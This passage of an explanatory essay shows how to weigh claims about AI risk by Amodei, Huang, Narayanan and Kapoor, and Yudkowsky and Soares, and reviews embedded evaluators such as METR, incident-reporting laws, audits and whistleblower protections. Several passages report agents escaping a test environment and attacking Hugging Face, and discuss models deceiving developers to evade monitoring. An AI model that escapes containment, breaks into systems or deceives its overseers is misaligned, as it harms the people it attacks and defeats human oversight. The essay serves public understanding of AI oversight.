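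Goldman's list can be turned into questions for a reader who has just seen a statement about AI risk:

1. What exactly is the speaker claiming? A vague phrase can hide several claims. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to that word because it makes good headlines but obscures the important issues.
2. Could the speaker know it?
3. Would the speaker have said it anyway, even if it were false?
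4. Can anyone check it?
5. Does the speaker's conduct match it?
6. How did the speaker's earlier claims turn out?

Motives come third because they hardly matter if the speaker could not have known the answer, and because people who start with motives often never ask the other questions. If a claim is easy to check, the reader can check it and skip the remaining questions.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, if safeguards fail to keep up. He did not predict that this will happen or give a probability.

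He can learn part of this from Anthropic's records, but not how good his rivals' safeguards or the internet's defenses will be next summer.

He might well have said it anyway, given his years of warnings and Anthropic's interest in a slowdown. His forecast is therefore some evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than the same forecast from someone who had always dismissed the danger.

Amodei's forecast will be hard to check. A swarm taking over the internet would be obvious, but if that hasn't happened by September 2027, he could still have been right, because developers may have improved their safeguards in time. Tests on simulated networks could show whether agents have the necessary skills, and he could have made his forecast more useful by naming a test result that would prove him wrong.

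Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. It let in outside evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". But the same month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. By September 23, METR (2026) had judged that model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, so much of the work on the model probably predated the essay. The release does not contradict Amodei, since he never proposed a halt, but it is hard to say what actions would contradict him.

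His earlier forecasts have tended to be right about the direction of change but too early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September 2025 that had not happened across the software industry, though AI was already writing much of the code at his own company. His warning is a good reason to test agents for these abilities now, but a poor basis for estimating the probability of a takeover.

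### Huang's case for speed

Huang's argument for developing AI quickly depends on his claim that developers can make it safe without slowing down. His opposition to new laws and his estimate of zero risk by 2030 are separate positions.

Huang knows a lot about chips and about how much computing power developers plan to buy. But Nvidia does not run its customers' agents or read their transcripts, so he has no special insight into how those agents behave. Nobody can know that the risk from systems that do not exist yet is exactly zero.

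Nvidia's chief executive would very likely have defended rapid AI development however great the risk, so his defence of it should hardly change anyone's estimate of that risk. Nvidia's conduct matches his words, since it supplies AI developers and invests in them, but it also makes money this way. An offer by Nvidia to pay for damage done by escaped agents would be stronger evidence that he believes what he says.

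His engineering claim can be checked over time. He will look right if developers keep speeding up and serious break-ins become rarer, with monitoring at least as good as today's. The summer of 2026 counts against him, although a new industry can learn from early failures. His estimate of zero is much harder to check, because someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would also expect the world to probably survive until 2030.

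Huang's record is of little help in judging what he says about risk. In March 2024 he guessed that AI would do well on every human test within five years, which now looks reasonable, but that forecast was about ability, not safety. In August 2026 he advised developers to pace themselves, and by mid-September he was telling them to run. Listeners should ignore his confidence and consider his argument that safety is an engineering problem, since the argument could be correct no matter who makes it.

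### A skeptic's claim

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan claim that people and organizations, more than models, set the pace of change. Their claim is about AI's overall effects and does not rule out sudden damage by a few agents.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, don't need access to unreleased models to know whether this is true, because the evidence is mostly about how businesses, hospitals and governments adopt technology. But their newsletter and book depend on a similar idea, so they would probably have repeated the claim this year even if the evidence had turned against it. Their repeating it is therefore weak evidence, but readers can check the claim against figures on how companies use AI and what happens to jobs.

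They published specific predictions that their critics could attack, and wrote a joint article with forecasters who expect much faster change. Someone who only wanted to protect a reputation would avoid both. Their record is mixed, because hospitals did keep employing radiologists, but AI caught up with human forecasters much faster than their work had suggested. Their claim is more useful for deciding how soon AI will transform hospitals than for guarding a server against attack.

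### An alarm-raiser's claim

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when anyone will build a superintelligence, so their claim that everyone would then die can be true even if nothing terrible happens for decades.

They infer this from how training works and from comparisons such as human evolution, so they can't know it the way OpenAI knows what its agents did in July. Given Yudkowsky's long history of similar warnings, they would have said it whatever the newest agents had done. Money is a poor explanation for these repeated warnings, but a listener still learns almost nothing new from hearing them again.

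Researchers can check the early steps of the argument, for instance by testing whether training gives models aims their developers did not intend, but they can't safely check the last step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on weaker systems cannot settle it. That may be true, but it also protects their conclusion from contrary evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's campaign to ban superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan, suggest that they believe superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. Yudkowsky's record includes a badly wrong forecast about nanotechnology and a comparatively good one about AI and mathematics. Neither forecast comes close to justifying near-certainty about extinction, so readers have to judge each step of the argument.

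### Facts, forecasts and proposals from the same person

Amodei's September essay contains all three kinds of statement, and a reader shouldn't give them equal weight.

| | "Incidents have happened at Anthropic" | "A swarm could soon take over the internet" | "Developers should slow down together" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could he know it? | Yes, from company records | Partly | Only some of the likely effects |
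| Would he have said it anyway? | Probably not, since it embarrasses Anthropic | Quite likely | Quite likely |
| Can others check it? | Yes, with access to the records | Only partly, in 2027 | The effects, but not the values |
| How much is his word worth? | A lot | Something | Very little |

A proposal for reducing risk depends partly on values. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI would speed up medical research, slowing AI down could lead to more deaths like his. People who know how agents behave have no special authority to decide how many such deaths are worth risking to make a catastrophe less likely.

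### Arguments do not depend on who makes them

After Amodei's essay appeared, Yann LeCun posted that Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly in 2019 and that everyone should now make fun of such warnings, according to Slashdot. This is a fair point about Amodei's record, but it doesn't answer his argument that researchers can learn from today's models, unlike those of 2023, how to control stronger ones. A reader can examine that argument without trusting Amodei.

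A speaker's stake matters when the argument depends on something only the speaker has seen. One reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, including at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, so they have to give it less weight or find someone who can verify it. A stake is also a reason to look for what the speaker left out, since even an honest argument can be one-sided. Reading the best reply is usually a better way to correct for this than guessing at motives.

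A conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is bad. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders have to worry about motives mainly because the companies hold the evidence. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, who are outside testers, inside every frontier developer. They can examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf. By November, Anthropic had made two very different arrangements for them.

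Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as a requirement, including financial independence from the company being evaluated, which is hard to reconcile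 with the Accenture arrangement.

Anthropic does not pay METR. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It does accept free use of the companies' models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but its access still depends on Anthropic's permission.

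Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models work (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the assessment, which is still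 better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR doesn't sell AI models.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

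The terms of METR's reviews differ from one report to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests, although METR approved the final text. Evaluators who see more confidential information may have to leave more out, so a report without redactions is not necessarily more thorough.

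SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's October terms, published after Gyges wrote this, address the fear of a veto but not the risk that Anthropic will end the arrangement. Social media companies did something similar when they took away much of the extensive data access they had given researchers in the mid-2010s.

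Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can fail. The Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators also examine only the companies that let them in. By mid-October OpenAI had not announced a plan of its own, although Altman had promised similar access a month earlier.

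### Compulsory reports and audits

Laws can require companies to do things they might otherwise stop doing. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect then, and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

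These laws could still miss much of what happened in the summer of 2026. California's definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualified.

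The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to discover one and still report it on time. The public may not hear about it after that, because California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymous summaries. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at July's rate. Congress may also override all three laws.

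Audits can fail if a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its books and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a factory was within the legal limit when it was not. In an experiment on a random half of the factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for auditors to be assigned by lottery, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution.

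The experiment supports Anthropic's stated preference for pooled funding. It would be harder to copy for AI, because pollution auditors measure something with an agreed unit and a legal limit, while the chance that an agent will escape has no agreed unit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

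### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon researched how to train models, so the law might not have protected him even if he had gone to the state's attorney general instead of posting on X. It probably doesn't cover METR's staff either, because they work for someone else, even though they have an employee's access.

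Legal protection also does little to offset financial incentives, so employees of a company that obeys the law can still stay quiet because they own its shares. Anonymity is difficult to keep when only five people knew about a failed test. A report from an unnamed employee needs the same scrutiny as any other statement, but is harder to assess because nobody can look up the employee's stake or record.

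### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear it. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify.

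A similar system for AI would have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff knew that agents had escaped a test environment weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers could have used that information to check their own systems. Confidentiality would also let companies admit problems they would otherwise hide from investors.

Aviation's reporting system has limits that would matter more for AI. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how often something goes wrong. Pilots have a strong reason to report dangers because they may die in the next crash, while a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server may lose very little. An anonymous report is also hard to trace to one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so rivals and journalists could often guess which one had written it.
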